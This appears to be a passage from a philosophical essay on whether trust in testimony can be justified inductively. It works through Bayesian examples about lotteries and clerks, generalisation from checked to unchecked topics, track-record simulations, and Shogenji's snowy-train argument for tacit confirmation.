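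Hearers outside the laboratory would probably be less suspicious. Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, and Levine points out that results at one rate of lying do not carry over to another, because people judge truths more accurately than lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. The participants were also judging strangers, typically from less than a minute of speech, and could not investigate what they heard. Bond and DePaulo found that seeing a speaker beforehand raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9% in the experiments that tested this. The experiments as a whole are strong evidence against Fricker's claim about manner, but they do not test how well hearers judge motive, opportunity or competence when they know the speaker's circumstances.

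A hearer who relies on such circumstances may therefore do better than the experiments suggest, which supports Kenyon's view. Street argues that people are adaptive lie detectors who make informed judgements from the context when a speaker's behaviour offers few useful clues. Dan Sperber goes further in his reply to Michaelian, *Speakers Are Honest because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013). He argues that hearers protect themselves by comparing what they hear with what they already know and by remembering who has misled them. On his view, speakers expect this and so are mostly honest, so vigilance can work even if hearers rarely detect a lie as it is told.

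Pantazi and colleagues (2018) are less optimistic about vigilance, citing evidence that people tend to believe information even after being told it is inaccurate. Sperber's argument also raises a problem for anyone who relies on a personal record. If speakers are honest because they expect hearers to catch them out, they should be most honest about what hearers can check. The record contains only reports that the hearer could check, so those reports would be more reliable than the rest.

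### From a rate to a single claim

If a newspaper is right 99% of the time, is each report in it 99% likely to be true? Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, took up this question in *Four Dissertations* (1767). According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), he used Bayes's results there to attack Hume's argument about miracles. Price pointed out that any particular lottery result is very improbable beforehand, yet people rightly believe it when a newspaper reports it. Hume's advice to weigh an event's improbability against the witness's reliability seems to rule this out. As Reppert observes, someone who took the advice literally would reject a newspaper's report of a lottery win because newspaper errors are more common than wins.

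Bayes' rule shows what this reasoning leaves out. If C is the claim and R is the report of it, the probability of the claim given the report is

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the probability of the claim before the report. P(R | C) is the chance of getting this report if the claim is true, and P(R | not C) is the chance of getting it if the claim is false.

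Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the winning number correctly 99% of the time. It reports that ticket 297,413 has won. Before the report, the chance that this ticket had won was one in a million. If some other ticket won, the newspaper had a 1% chance of printing one of the 999,999 wrong numbers. If all of them were equally likely, the chance of printing 297,413 by mistake was about one in a hundred million. By Bayes' rule, the report is still 99% likely to be true, because a mistake was so unlikely to produce this particular number.

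Suppose a clerk looks up a customer's ticket and tells her only whether it has won. He is also right 99% of the time, for winning and losing tickets alike. He says it has won. If he looked up all million tickets, he would probably identify the one winner, but he would also announce a win for about 10,000 losing tickets. The chance that the customer has won is therefore only about 1 in 10,000. The clerk is as reliable as the newspaper and the event is just as unlikely, but every mistake he makes about a losing ticket produces the same false report, "you have won". A hearer therefore has to consider how likely the claim was to begin with and how likely the source was to make this particular mistake, as well as how often the source is right.

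Fricker advises hearers to judge a speaker's trustworthiness before considering how unlikely his claim is, so that they don't confuse the two kinds of evidence. That is sensible for a single claim, but a series of unlikely claims can also be evidence about the speaker. *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* discusses Henry, who tells one extraordinary story after another. Each story is evidence for only one event, but they all add to the evidence that Henry is a liar, much as people would begin to suspect fraud if the same person kept winning the lottery.

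## What would carry success on checked topics over to unchecked ones?

The traveller has checked what people told her about trains, the weather and what was in the fridge, and nearly all of it was true. A doctor then tells her that the mole on her shoulder is harmless, and a museum guide tells her that Hannibal took elephants over the Alps. She can't check either claim, and neither has much in common with a train time except that somebody told her it. Why should people's accuracy about trains be evidence that they are right about medicine or ancient history?

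### Predicting the rate for a new topic

A simple statistical model gives each topic its own rate of truth. The rates scatter around an overall average, and the traveller uses the topics she has checked to predict the rate for one she hasn't. Suppose she has checked k topics and made n checks in each. Let t² be the variance (a measure of spread) of the rates between topics, and s² the variance of single checks within a topic. If she predicts that the new topic's rate will equal the average of all her results, the variance of her error is about

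t² + t²/k + s²/(kn)

The first term arises because the new topic will differ from the average topic, and no amount of checking reduces it. The middle term comes from luck in which topics she checked, so it shrinks only if she checks more topics. The last term comes from luck in the individual checks, and any extra check reduces it.

Her typical error is the square root of the whole sum. Suppose t is 0.1, so that topics typically differ from the average by ten percentage points, and she has checked ten topics. Then her typical error can't fall below the square root of 0.011, or about 0.105, even if she makes a million checks in each topic. The table shows her typical error for different amounts of checking if the average rate is 90%, which makes s² about 0.08.

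| Topics checked | Checks in each | Total checks | Typical error for a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 14.4 points |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 12.6 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10.9 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10.4 points |

A hundred checks on a hundred different topics are slightly better evidence of how reliable testimony is in general than ten thousand checks on ten topics. Someone who wants to know this should therefore check a few claims on as many topics as possible.

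An error of ten points in the rate for a whole topic may not matter for a single report. If topics average 90%, a report on a topic picked at random has a 90% chance of being true, however much the topics vary. The variation matters more to someone who takes many reports on one topic, as a patient does over the years, because if medicine is a bad topic she will get a lot of errors together. The traveller could use the average for the doctor's one remark about the mole, provided that medicine belongs in the same pool as trains and weather.

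### Why the new topic is not a random draw

The formula holds only if the new topic is like a random draw from the pool that supplied the checked ones. That condition isn't met here, since trains and weather got into her record because she could check them. If the topics she can't check average only 70%, her prediction of 90% will be twenty points too high on average, and the formula has no term for this error.

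A listener could look for a trend, since some of her checks were harder than others. Suppose 98% of the reports she could check at a glance were true, 95% of those that took her an hour, and 92% of those that took her a week. She would then have reason to expect a rate below 92% for reports about medicine, which she cannot check. If the rate stayed level instead, she would have some reason to think that ease of checking makes no difference. But reports about medicine and ancient history are harder for her to check than any she has checked, so she would have to assume that whatever pattern she found continues to those reports. It may not, because speakers may take care with claims she could check in a week but not with claims she can never check.

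She might look for something that produces true reports on both the checked topic and the unchecked one, instead of treating topics as a sample. For a single speaker, it could be general good judgement. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests choosing an economist without learning economics by trusting those who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when this was a fringe view. If they could pick out the truth from many competing claims in one field, perhaps they can do it in another.

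An economist who backed one unpopular theory that turned out right may also have backed ten that turned out wrong. Lipton also points out that people judge competence one area at a time. It is easier to believe that success in one area will carry over to another when the two share methods or knowledge. In *Track Records*, Huang gives the examples of a firm whose success with electric cars might be evidence about its electric helicopters, and an analyst whose forecasts for the energy sector might indicate how well she will forecast renewable energy. The work of a doctor and that of a railway clerk share very little in methods or knowledge.

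A hearer who can't tell who has been right may instead trust people who agree with her. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) models agents who work on two unrelated problems and put more trust in evidence from those whose beliefs on both are similar to their own. This carries trust from one topic to another without any record of who has been right. If the hearer is wrong about one problem, she will distrust the evidence of people who are right about it, including their evidence on the other problem.

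### A hypothesis that ordinary checks can't rule out

The difficulty is clearest when the traveller compares explanations of her good record. Suppose she considers only three hypotheses:

- *Reliable everywhere*: 95% of what people tell her is true, whatever the topic.
- *Reliable only where checkable*: 95% of the reports she can check are true, but only half of the others.
- *Unreliable*: half of all reports are true.

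Before checking any reports, she gives these hypotheses probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50%. She then checks one report after another and finds every one true. Bayes' rule gives the following rounded results.

| Successful checks | Reliable everywhere | Reliable only where checkable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 86.5% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

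Ten successful checks are enough to rule out "unreliable". But "reliable everywhere" is nine times as probable as "reliable only where checkable" in every row. That ratio will be the same after a million successful checks, because both hypotheses give each check a 95% chance of success.

She has still learned something about the mole from the checks. She put the chance that an unchecked report was true at about 70% before them and puts it at about 90% now. But this rise depends on the nine-to-one odds she started with. Her brother might start with the same 50% for "unreliable" but give 5% to "reliable everywhere" and 45% to "reliable only where checkable". After the same checks, he would put the chance that an unchecked report was true at about 55%, barely more than the 52% he began with. Checking more trains together would not bring their estimates any closer.

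Her brother's view is plausible. If speakers are honest because they expect hearers to catch them out, as Sperber argues, they have less reason to be honest when nobody can. Sincere speakers may also be less reliable on unchecked topics, because their mistakes go uncorrected. Someone who is wrong about when the last train leaves will miss it and learn the right time, but can go on repeating a mistaken account of why Rome fell. So the traveller needs some reason for her nine to one besides the checks.

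### Honesty, shame and reputation

One possible answer comes from Hume's remarks about human nature. As Faulkner reads him, Hume relies on people's inclination to truth and their shame at being caught in a falsehood. The inclination would keep informants honest on any topic, including Hannibal, but shame would do so only where a falsehood could be detected. The traveller can't tell from her record which of the two kept her informants honest, because both favoured honesty on the topics she could check.

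The traveller's own honesty helps a little, since she tells the truth even about things nobody could check, such as her dreams. To go beyond her own case, Faulkner's Hume has to suppose that human nature is uniform, much as anyone reasoning by induction has to suppose that nature is. The traveller can see that the people around her behave alike in many ways. But when she reads that senators killed Caesar on the Ides of March, Hume's example, her belief depends on a chain of writers reaching back to people who were there. To apply what she knows of human nature to that chain, she has to assume that Romans were like her neighbours in this respect, and most of the evidence for that comes from what Romans wrote about themselves.

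The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that speakers rarely gain anything by lying, and that lying is usually more trouble than honesty. This is a good point about subjects in which the speaker has no stake. The museum guide, for example, gains nothing by making up a story about Hannibal's elephants. But the guide may not have much reason to get the facts right either, since visitors will be just as pleased with a legend.

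Concern for reputation seems to give speakers a reason to be accurate only about what others can check. In the Encyclopedia's example, gossip columnists have to be accurate in the "readily verified portions" of their reports, but a columnist who was careful about those could invent everything else. A speaker who doesn't know which statements someone will check has a reason to be careful with all of them. A doctor, for example, can't tell which of her patients will ask for a second opinion, so to avoid embarrassment she has to be careful with all of them, including the many who will never ask.

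This suggests a better line, between claims that someone could check and claims that no one could. The doctor cares whether anyone might expose her mistake, and the traveller is only one of the people who might. Another doctor could examine the mole, or a laboratory could test it. As the Encyclopedia stresses, scientists can build careers on finding errors in one another's work. So other people can check much of what the traveller can't, and the chance of being caught affects how people behave. This makes her brother's hypothesis much less worrying for medicine. The chance of being caught offers less reassurance about ancient history. Historians can catch a colleague who misquotes Livy on Hannibal's march, but Livy wrote about two centuries after the march, and nobody was in a position to catch him if he made up a detail.

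Shogenji's objection to arguments from human nature applies here too, because the traveller learned almost everything she knows about second opinions, laboratories and scientific rivalry from other people. Her own observations modestly favour "reliable everywhere" for honesty, but they provide very little evidence about competence.

### The best explanation of what people say

Lipton thinks it is a mistake to look for a correlation between reports and facts. He distinguishes "horizontal" induction, in which we expect more of what we have already observed, from "vertical" induction, in which we infer something we often could not observe. Scientists reason vertically when they infer that unseen particles exist because the particles would best explain their data. They do this without having observed a correlation between the particles and the data.

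On this account of testimony, a hearer should believe a claim if its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it. Lipton, drawing on Fricker, describes asking a ticket-seller the price of a return to Sheffield. The ticket-seller says thirty-six pounds. The best explanation is that she knows the price and has no wish to deceive him, and he can infer this without first checking the price himself. If she had said thirty-six pence, a slip of the tongue would have been a better explanation, and he would not have believed her.

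The same reasoning might break the deadlock between the traveller and her brother. She explains the good record by saying that people generally want to inform others and know what they are talking about, whether or not anyone can check. If speakers adjusted their honesty to what each hearer could check, they would have to keep track of what that was, and often they couldn't. A stranger giving directions doesn't know whether the traveller has a map in her bag. This more complicated explanation also accounts for nothing in her record that the simpler one doesn't. Under Shogenji's ground rules, she can take inductive reasoning for granted, and that ordinarily includes preferring simple explanations. She therefore seems to have a reason for her nine to one that she didn't get from anybody else.

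It is a decent reason to expect people to be honest about unchecked topics. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to be competent, because the brother can also explain the record without supposing that speakers keep track of anything. He can say that people get things right when they discover their mistakes, as passengers learn about trains by missing some. This explanation is as simple as his sister's, and it predicts that people will do worse on subjects where they never find out that they were wrong.

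The argument also relies on more testimony than it seems to. Lipton accepts that many of the beliefs a hearer uses to judge explanations came from other people. He could tell that thirty-six pence was too little because he knew roughly what rail travel costs, and he presumably learned that from price lists and ticket-sellers. He therefore gives up on justifying testimony from premises that don't depend on it, and hopes only to show that people judge testimony by the same rules of inference they use for everything else. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't give the traveller the independent support she was looking for.

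The Encyclopedia also questions how far being the best explanation of something justifies believing it. Scientists usually test the most plausible explanation of their observations before accepting it. In the Encyclopedia's example, a stranger in New York tells someone to take the A or E train, but she vaguely remembers a report of smoke on one of the lines. The best explanation of the stranger's answer is still that he believes it and wants to help, yet she now has good reason to question it. She can test the explanation by going to the platform, but no such test is available in the Hannibal case, where she would have to accept the explanation on its plausibility alone.

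### Is testimony a single kind of thing?

Some inductions need hardly any instances. A chemist who melts one pure sample of tin has learned the melting point of all tin, and a birdwatcher doesn't need to see a thousand members of a species to learn its colour. In 1994 Frederick Schmitt suggested that testimony might be like this. If there is a necessary connection between being testimony and being probably true, a few successful checks might be enough. Michaelian turned this suggestion into a full replacement for Hume's argument:

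1. Members of a natural kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. (Michaelian takes this account from the philosopher Richard Boyd.)
2. Testimony is a natural kind. Its properties include conveying information about what someone has observed, being honest and being usually accurate.
3. The mechanism is the propensity to speak the truth that Reid described, though natural selection produced it, and not an Author of Nature.
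4. Even a small sample of a natural kind is likely to show how common the kind's essential properties are.
5. Therefore a hearer who has checked a few reports can conclude that testimony is generally reliable.

Most of the argument concerns the third step. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animals signal in order to manipulate one another, which would give little reason to expect honest signals. They later revised this view because receivers also evolve ways to resist manipulation. Michaelian concludes that signalling can last only if it benefits both sides, and that it can't benefit receivers unless most signals are accurate, because creatures that accept too many false ones tend to die before they reproduce. Sperber had objected that people sometimes gain by lying and that others don't always gain by punishing them. Michaelian replies that people can be disposed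 to honesty and still lie in such cases, just as they can be disposed to trust without believing everything.

This account plausibly explains why people tell the truth about leopards, since someone who wrongly believes that there is no leopard behind the rock may die before having children. But natural selection can select against a false belief only if acting on the belief does some harm, and a man who wrongly believes that his great-grandfather killed a leopard will do as well as anyone else, perhaps better. If evolution made speakers accurate on topics where mistakes hurt their hearers, those are roughly the topics on which hearers eventually discover the mistakes. The brother can therefore accept the whole evolutionary argument and keep his hypothesis.

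Michaelian also limits the argument to what Coady calls natural testimony, such as directions to the post office or an account of an accident, on subjects that ordinary people are good at observing. Michaelian agrees that on other topics speakers may be unreliable because they lack competence. The argument therefore doesn't cover the claim that a mole is harmless, or a museum guide's account of Hannibal. It reduces the number of checks a hearer needs on everyday topics, but it doesn't justify extending her trust from those topics to specialised ones. For a long time people took jade for one stone, but it is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and nobody can learn the hardness of jadeite by scratching nephrite. Everyday reports and expert claims may likewise be two different kinds of testimony, in which case checking the first would not show whether the second is reliable.

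As for testimony, the traveller has not watched natural selection at work, and she knows about Dawkins and Krebs only from reading. Michaelian answers that she needn't know any of this. Only externalists can use this argument, because they hold that a belief can be justified by the believer's method being in fact reliable, even if she can't show that it is. On that view, if testimony is a natural kind, a traveller who generalises from a few checks is justified even if she has never heard of the theory. This avoids the circle, but it won't help her settle the disagreement with her brother, because each of them can only say that if the facts are as they suppose, their own way of reasoning is the reliable one.

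### Claims that become checkable later

Goldman described a more promising kind of evidence in a 2001 article about how a novice can choose between rival experts. Some claims that a novice can't check when an expert makes them become easy to check later. For example, an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse on a certain date. The novice can't follow the calculation, but on the day she can go outside and see whether the sky darkens.

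A correct eclipse prediction is much stronger evidence of reliability than a correct train time, because guessing would almost never produce it. Any given place sees a total eclipse about once in 375 years on average, so someone who named a day at random would have less than one chance in 100,000 of being right. The novice has also learned something about the method behind the prediction. Astronomers can run the same calculation backwards to work out when eclipses darkened ancient cities, which gives historians dates for battles and deaths. Success with eclipses that people can watch carries over to ancient ones that nobody can now check by looking, because the same calculation produces both claims. It carries over imperfectly, because the further back astronomers go, the more they need to know about how the earth's rotation has slowed, and they have worked that out partly from ancient reports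 of eclipses.

The eclipse does not refute the brother's hypothesis, because the astronomer knew people would look up. The brother can restate the hypothesis as "reliable only where speakers expect a check sooner or later". To test that, his sister needs checks the speaker did not expect. Suppose the man who described his adventures abroad twenty years ago mentioned a yellow church beside the harbour of a remote town. He had no reason to think she would ever go there, but her ship puts in for repairs and she sees the harbour for herself.

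Checks like this can shift the odds, which ordinary checks leave unchanged. If "reliable everywhere" gives such a claim a 95% chance of being true and the brother's hypothesis gives it 50%, each success multiplies the odds in favor of "reliable everywhere" by 1.9. Three successes would raise her odds from 9 to 1 to about 62 to 1. A failure would change the odds more, since a false claim is ten times as likely on the brother's hypothesis. If she visits once and finds no yellow church, her odds fall from 9 to 1 to slightly worse than even.

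She could make a few of these checks without help from anyone, so they are the best evidence available to her under the strict rules. But they will always be rare, and they come only from claims that turned out to be checkable. Her brother can retreat again and say that people are reliable except where no check will ever come. No observation could change the odds against that hypothesis. But the further he retreats, the harder it is for him to explain why reliability should stop exactly there, since a speaker who doesn't know which of his claims will be checked can hardly be careless only about the others.

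### When a good record misleads

Goldman's eclipse example gives some hope that novices could identify experts if they had full and accurate records of past predictions. Huang tested this with a computer simulation in which the records are perfect. Each agent tries to estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. In every round, each agent tosses the coin once and updates its estimate, some more accurately than others. All of them can see how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the agents use only their own tosses. In the other, they also move towards the opinions of the agents with the best records. Agents differ in how many others they consult, from the top 5% to the top half.

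The agents who used the records ended up less accurate on average than those who ignored them. The most consulted agents were also much less likely to be the accurate ones. Huang traces this to the early rounds, when a good record is mostly luck. The lucky agents attract followers, and their mistakes spread. By the time there are enough tosses to separate skill from luck, the agents' opinions are too similar to be distinguished by their records. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, an agent who says 72% scores only 0.0004 worse per toss, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one who says 70%. The agents became much more accurate when they waited until the 51st round to consult anyone, and improved less when half of them chose whom to consult at random.

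Other models give more hopeful results. In *The emergent basis of expert trust*, agents learn whom to trust from their own dealings with one another, without reasoning about track records, and the community comes to rely on its most successful members. It does even better when the agents share what they know about reputations. Huang discusses a similarly hopeful model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, and suggests that it works partly because the agents learn slowly. They consult one another almost at random for a long time, so a lucky few can't take over at the start. The models suggest that a record is good evidence if the expert built it over a long time and mostly by her own work, but much weaker evidence if she built it by following whoever was already successful. All of these agents also work on problems where the truth is regularly revealed, as it is with coins, so even the hopeful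 results concern topics where checks are plentiful.

Nobody in Huang's simulation tries to look good, but real experts do. Fan (2026), in *Regulating Strategic Track-Record Building*, uses mathematical models to argue that track records help a novice, as Goldman thought, but that an expert can sway her by building the record strategically, even when she has full information about it. Suppose, for example, that an agency has 100 forecasters, of whom 30 are skilled, and clients will hire anyone who is at least 50% likely to be skilled. If the agency has its forecasters practise on hard questions, only the skilled ones get perfect records, and clients hire 30 people. So the agency chooses easier questions, which all 30 skilled forecasters and 30 of the others get right. A forecaster with a perfect record is then exactly 50% likely to be skilled, so clients hire all 60.

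The clients know how the agency chose the questions, and every answer in the records is correct. They have no better option than to hire on those terms, although half of the people they hire have no skill. The skilled and unskilled forecasters will differ on the hard questions, where the clients need help and the agency has made sure there is no record. Fan concludes that only institutional regulation can overcome this kind of influence. One such rule might require somebody other than the agency to set the questions. A client who relies on such a rule needs to know that it exists and that someone enforces it, and she will normally have learned both from other people.

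## Can the reliability of testimony be tested while testimony is in use?

Under the strict rules, the client can't use what other people told her about the rule, and the traveller can't use what she has heard about laboratories and second opinions. Shogenji keeps those rules but argues that they forbid less than they seem to. The traveller can't assume that what people have told her is true, but she can still ask what she should see if it were true, and then check whether she sees it.

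### Three ways to assume something

Shogenji starts by distinguishing three senses of "assume". A presupposition is something we take for granted throughout an inquiry, as a surveyor takes geometry for granted. A presumption is something we treat as true until evidence turns up against it, as a court treats a defendant as innocent. A hypothesis is something we suppose for the sake of argument without believing it. For example, someone who wants to prove that there is no largest whole number supposes that there is one, adds 1 to it and gets a contradiction. She assumes that a largest number exists, but she doesn't believe it.

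A hearer who presumes that testimony is credible can't offer its credibility as her conclusion, and the presumption would make her an anti-reductionist anyway. But she can treat its credibility as a hypothesis. Scientists suppose that a theory is true, work out what they should observe if it is, and check whether they observe it. Some expect the theory to pass and others expect it to fail, but Shogenji regards these expectations as psychological facts that don't affect the logic. He therefore treats the credibility hypothesis, the claim that testimony is generally true, as what the hearer is testing and not as one of her background beliefs.

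### Snow on a train

Someone tells a hearer that it is snowing in Maine. The hearer can't go there to look, but other people have told her that southbound trains usually come from Maine. She walks to the station and sees a southbound train with snow on its roof.

She did not see where the train came from. If she reasons that it came from Maine, that the report of snow was therefore true, and that testimony is therefore reliable, she has trusted one piece of testimony in order to check another. Shogenji avoids this by separating two things that her background belief runs together. She knows that people *said* southbound trains come from Maine, because she heard them. Whether what they said is *true* is a further question, and she leaves it to the hypothesis. Her reasoning then goes like this:

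1. She has heard that it is snowing in Maine and that southbound trains usually come from there.
2. If testimony is generally credible, both reports are probably true, so she should expect snow on the roof of a southbound train.
3. If testimony is not generally credible, she has no particular reason to expect it.
4. She sees snow on the roof.
5. Therefore it is more probable than before that testimony is generally credible.

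She can accept the first four steps without believing either report. The fifth follows from the rules of probability. Let C be the credibility hypothesis, N the observation of snow on the roof, and T the fact that people made these reports. Then

P(C | N & T) / P(C | T) = P(N | C & T) / P(N | T)

The two sides are equal because each is P(C & N | T) divided by the product of P(C | T) and P(N | T). If C makes N more probable, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the left-hand side is too, which means that N makes C more probable. This holds as long as neither C nor N has a probability of zero to begin with.

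Suppose she starts by giving C a probability of 0.5. She thinks the chance of seeing snow on the roof is 0.8 if C is true and 0.1 if it is false, so the overall chance of seeing snow is 0.45. When she sees the snow, the probability of C rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45, or about 0.89. A second, independent observation with the same likelihoods would raise it to about 0.98.

The test could also have gone against her, since a bare roof would have lowered the probability of C to about 0.18. Before she looks, she has a 45% chance of ending up at 0.89 and a 55% chance of ending up at 0.18, which average out to her starting probability of 0.5. A really circular test has no such risk. Someone who checks a guidebook by looking inside it for the sentence "this guidebook is accurate" is as likely to find it in a bad guidebook as in a good one. Because the two likelihoods are equal, the same formula leaves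 the probability that the guidebook is accurate unchanged.

If this is right, the hearer recovers much of the evidence that the dilemma ruled out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, James Van Cleve says he has verified thousands of ordinary reports by finding beer in the fridge, or a restroom down the hall, where someone told him to look. A strict critic would object that the sign on the restroom door is itself testimony. On Shogenji's method, the sign is one more report in the bundle, and the hearer sees for herself the washbasins behind the door. The traveller can use the sign outside the cathedral in the same way, and the reader on the beach can use her calendar, definition of sunset and time signal.

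### Confirmation that nobody sets out to get

Hardly anyone goes to a station to inspect the roofs of trains, but Shogenji argues that hearers get the same kind of support without trying. He borrows the idea of tacit confirmation from Jonathan Adler's article *Conservatism and tacit confirmation* (1990). People constantly form expectations that depend on what others have told them. For example, a report of heavy rain leads them to expect late travellers and no baseball. When the traveller visits her brother, she relies on a timetable, a departure board, a street name and the address he gave her, and then he opens the door. She was not trying to test those reports, but if they had been unreliable she would probably have ended up at a stranger's door, so finding her brother there is evidence for the credibility hypothesis.

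A single success of this kind may add very little. Suppose an expectation has a 63% chance of coming true if testimony is credible and a 60% chance if it is not. Each success then multiplies the odds on C by 1.05. After a hundred independent successes, the odds are about 130 times higher, which raises a probability of 50% to more than 99%. Shogenji gives no figures of his own but thinks the cumulative effect "should be sufficient" to justify trust.

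Adler applied the idea to a wider problem. Any reason for a belief seems to need a further reason, and foundationalists stop this regress with basic beliefs that need no support from others. According to Earl Conee's review of Adler's 2002 book, *Belief's Own Ethics*, Adler stops it with background beliefs that experience has tacitly confirmed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony, Adler also reports Shogenji's reply approvingly and describes the practice of testimony as extremely well confirmed by its "overwhelming success".

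Adler's version is less strict than Shogenji's. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he wrote that people who learn to take part in the practice of testimony inherit knowledge of how well it works. Under the strict rules, a child can count the occasions when her own expectations came true as evidence, but not this inherited knowledge, because she got it from adults.

The Internet Encyclopedia calls Shogenji's defence of reductionism unique and suggests that his opponents could reply by giving up the claim that nobody can interpret speech without assuming that most of it is true. That would weaken the other half of his case, which applies the same reasoning to learning a language. It would not affect his Maine argument about the snow on the train, which opponents would have to challenge by examining its numbers.

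### Where the numbers come from

The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the source of the likelihoods and prior probabilities as a key question for any Bayesian account of testimony. In the Maine case, the hearer can work out the likelihoods fairly well. If "generally credible" means that 95% of reports are true, and errors in the two reports are independent, both reports she hears will be true about 90% of the time. If snow is still on the roof at the end of the journey in 88% of those cases, the chance of seeing snow is about 0.8, including the few occasions when a report is false but the roof is snowy anyway.

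The other likelihood, 0.1, is right if reports have no connection with the facts and one southbound train in ten has lately had snow on its roof, which she can find out by watching trains. In a hard winter, with snow on seven trains in ten, the same observation would raise C only from 50% to about 55%. But the hypothesis that reports have no connection with the facts is also easy to discredit. If "not credible" instead means that half of all reports are true, the chance of snow on the roof is about 0.3, since the two reports she heard might well both be true. One observation then raises C from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. So the strength of the argument depends on how unreliable the hearer thinks testimony would be if it were not credible.

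Her starting probability for C is harder to justify, but it matters less. The table uses the original likelihoods, 0.8 and 0.1, and assumes the observations are independent.

| Starting probability of C | After 1 success | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 98% | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 84% | 98% |

Someone who starts out thinking that testimony is almost certainly worthless will change her mind after seeing four trains with snow on them. Only someone who starts out giving zero probability to testimony being reliable will never change her mind.

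A hearer who gives C a starting probability of 1% doesn't trust what people tell her, and nobody would call this a presumption in favour of testimony. So it seems too harsh to object, as an anti-reductionist might, that any starting probability above zero already gives testimony some unearned credit. Her starting point doesn't come from perception or memory, or from the rules of probability, which only govern how she changes her opinion. But the same is true when she infers from past experience that a dropped cup will fall. If this is a problem for reductionists, they share it with everyone who reasons by induction.

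Snowy trains are still not evidence for C over a rival hypothesis that gives the snow the same probability. One such rival is the view of the traveller's brother that testimony is reliable only where it can be checked.

### How much of testimony the snow supports

Philosophers of science discuss a related difficulty called the tacking problem. Suppose a horoscope predicts that the sun will rise tomorrow and that a reader will inherit a fortune. When the sun rises, the whole prediction becomes slightly more probable because one part can no longer fail, but the reader has no more reason than before to expect any money. The credibility hypothesis may face a similar problem, since it covers reports about medieval kings as well as reports about trains, and confirming the reports about trains may give no reason to believe those about kings.

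Shogenji considers this worry in his argument about language. He answers that the credibility hypothesis is not superfluous, because without it the hearer would have no good reason to expect what she observes. She does need a hypothesis about her informants' credibility, but a narrower one would be enough. If people are credible about weather and railways, she should expect snow on the roof, however credible they are about medieval kings. This is Fricker's rag-bag problem, which Jennifer Lackey also raises, according to the Internet Encyclopedia.

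Tacit confirmation gives Shogenji part of an answer. What people expect in an ordinary week depends on reports about addresses, prices, illnesses, machines and other people's plans, so the narrower hypothesis has to be widened repeatedly to cover them. If a doctor says that a rash will clear up within a week of changing washing powder and it does, the hypothesis has to cover medicine too. But what the museum guide says about Hannibal makes no difference to anything the traveller will ever see, so she still has to extrapolate on subjects like that.

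### When the roof is bare

Suppose she goes to the station and the roof is bare. Perhaps testimony is not generally credible, or perhaps it is, but one of these two reports was false or the snow blew off on the way. She cannot tell which from any single observation, and she may be tempted to choose the explanation she minds least.

She can still calculate how to divide the blame. If she initially gave C a probability of 50%, it falls to 18%. If she had already seen two snowy roofs and gave C a probability of 98%, it falls only to about 93%. Assuming testimony is credible, she should raise the probability that the report of snow was false from 5% to about 23%, and do the same for the report about the trains. The most likely single explanation would then be that both reports were true and the snow came off. So it is reasonable for someone with long experience of good testimony to suspect the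 wind first, and for a newcomer to suspect the people who spoke to her.

She must apply this to every failure, even when she has a good excuse. If she attributes every bare roof to the wind and leaves C unchanged, she has decided in advance that nothing will count against testimony, so she can't count the snowy roofs in its favour. This danger is greater for tacit confirmation than for a deliberate test, because nobody writes the expectation down beforehand, and when her brother isn't at home, she will suppose that he has gone out for milk and forget about it.

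Adler thought that people usually make the opposite mistake. In the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he wrote that people expect correct testimony and so hardly notice it, but remember false testimony much better. Someone who judges by the cases she can recall will therefore think testimony less reliable than it is. This sounds right for striking errors, such as directions that led to a locked gate, though the entry offers no measurements. But she probably also overlooks small errors that are easy to excuse, so she could either underestimate or overestimate how reliable the testimony she has received is.

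### Counting the same thing twice

The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 requires the second observation to be independent of the first. If she waits ten minutes and sees another snowy train from the same direction, she should hardly change her opinion. Once the first train had snow on it, the second was likely to have snow whether or not testimony is credible, because both came through the same weather. To learn as much again, she needs new reports and a new observation. For example, a stranger could tell her about the tide, and she could then look at the harbour.

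Everyday confirmations depend on one another in less obvious ways. A commuter whose train has come on time every morning for a year has had about 230 expectations confirmed, but these confirmations mostly test one timetable. In the earlier example, a hundred weak successes raised a probability from 50% to 99%. If those successes came in ten groups of ten, and each group carried no more information than a single success, they would raise it only to about 62%.

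Adler replies that the verifications take place in diverse settings, with "different informants under different conditions". This fairly describes most people's lives, and it means that not everything depends on one or two sources. It doesn't show how many independent groups there are, and the hearer would have trouble counting them, since she often learns from other people where her informants got their information. She could rely less on the number of her successes and more on a few that would have been very surprising if testimony were not credible. A bus that comes every day is weak evidence, because she could have predicted it from yesterday's bus without believing anyone. A stranger's correct directions to an unmarked path that she would never have found are much stronger evidence, and according to the table she needs only about four results as strong as the snowy train.

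### Does the hearer have to do the sum?

People don't work through Bayes' rule before believing what they are told. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes Alvin Plantinga's example of a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country. The boy believes it without reflecting that his father has usually proved right. If justification requires the hearer to make the inference, the Maine argument justifies almost nobody's trust.

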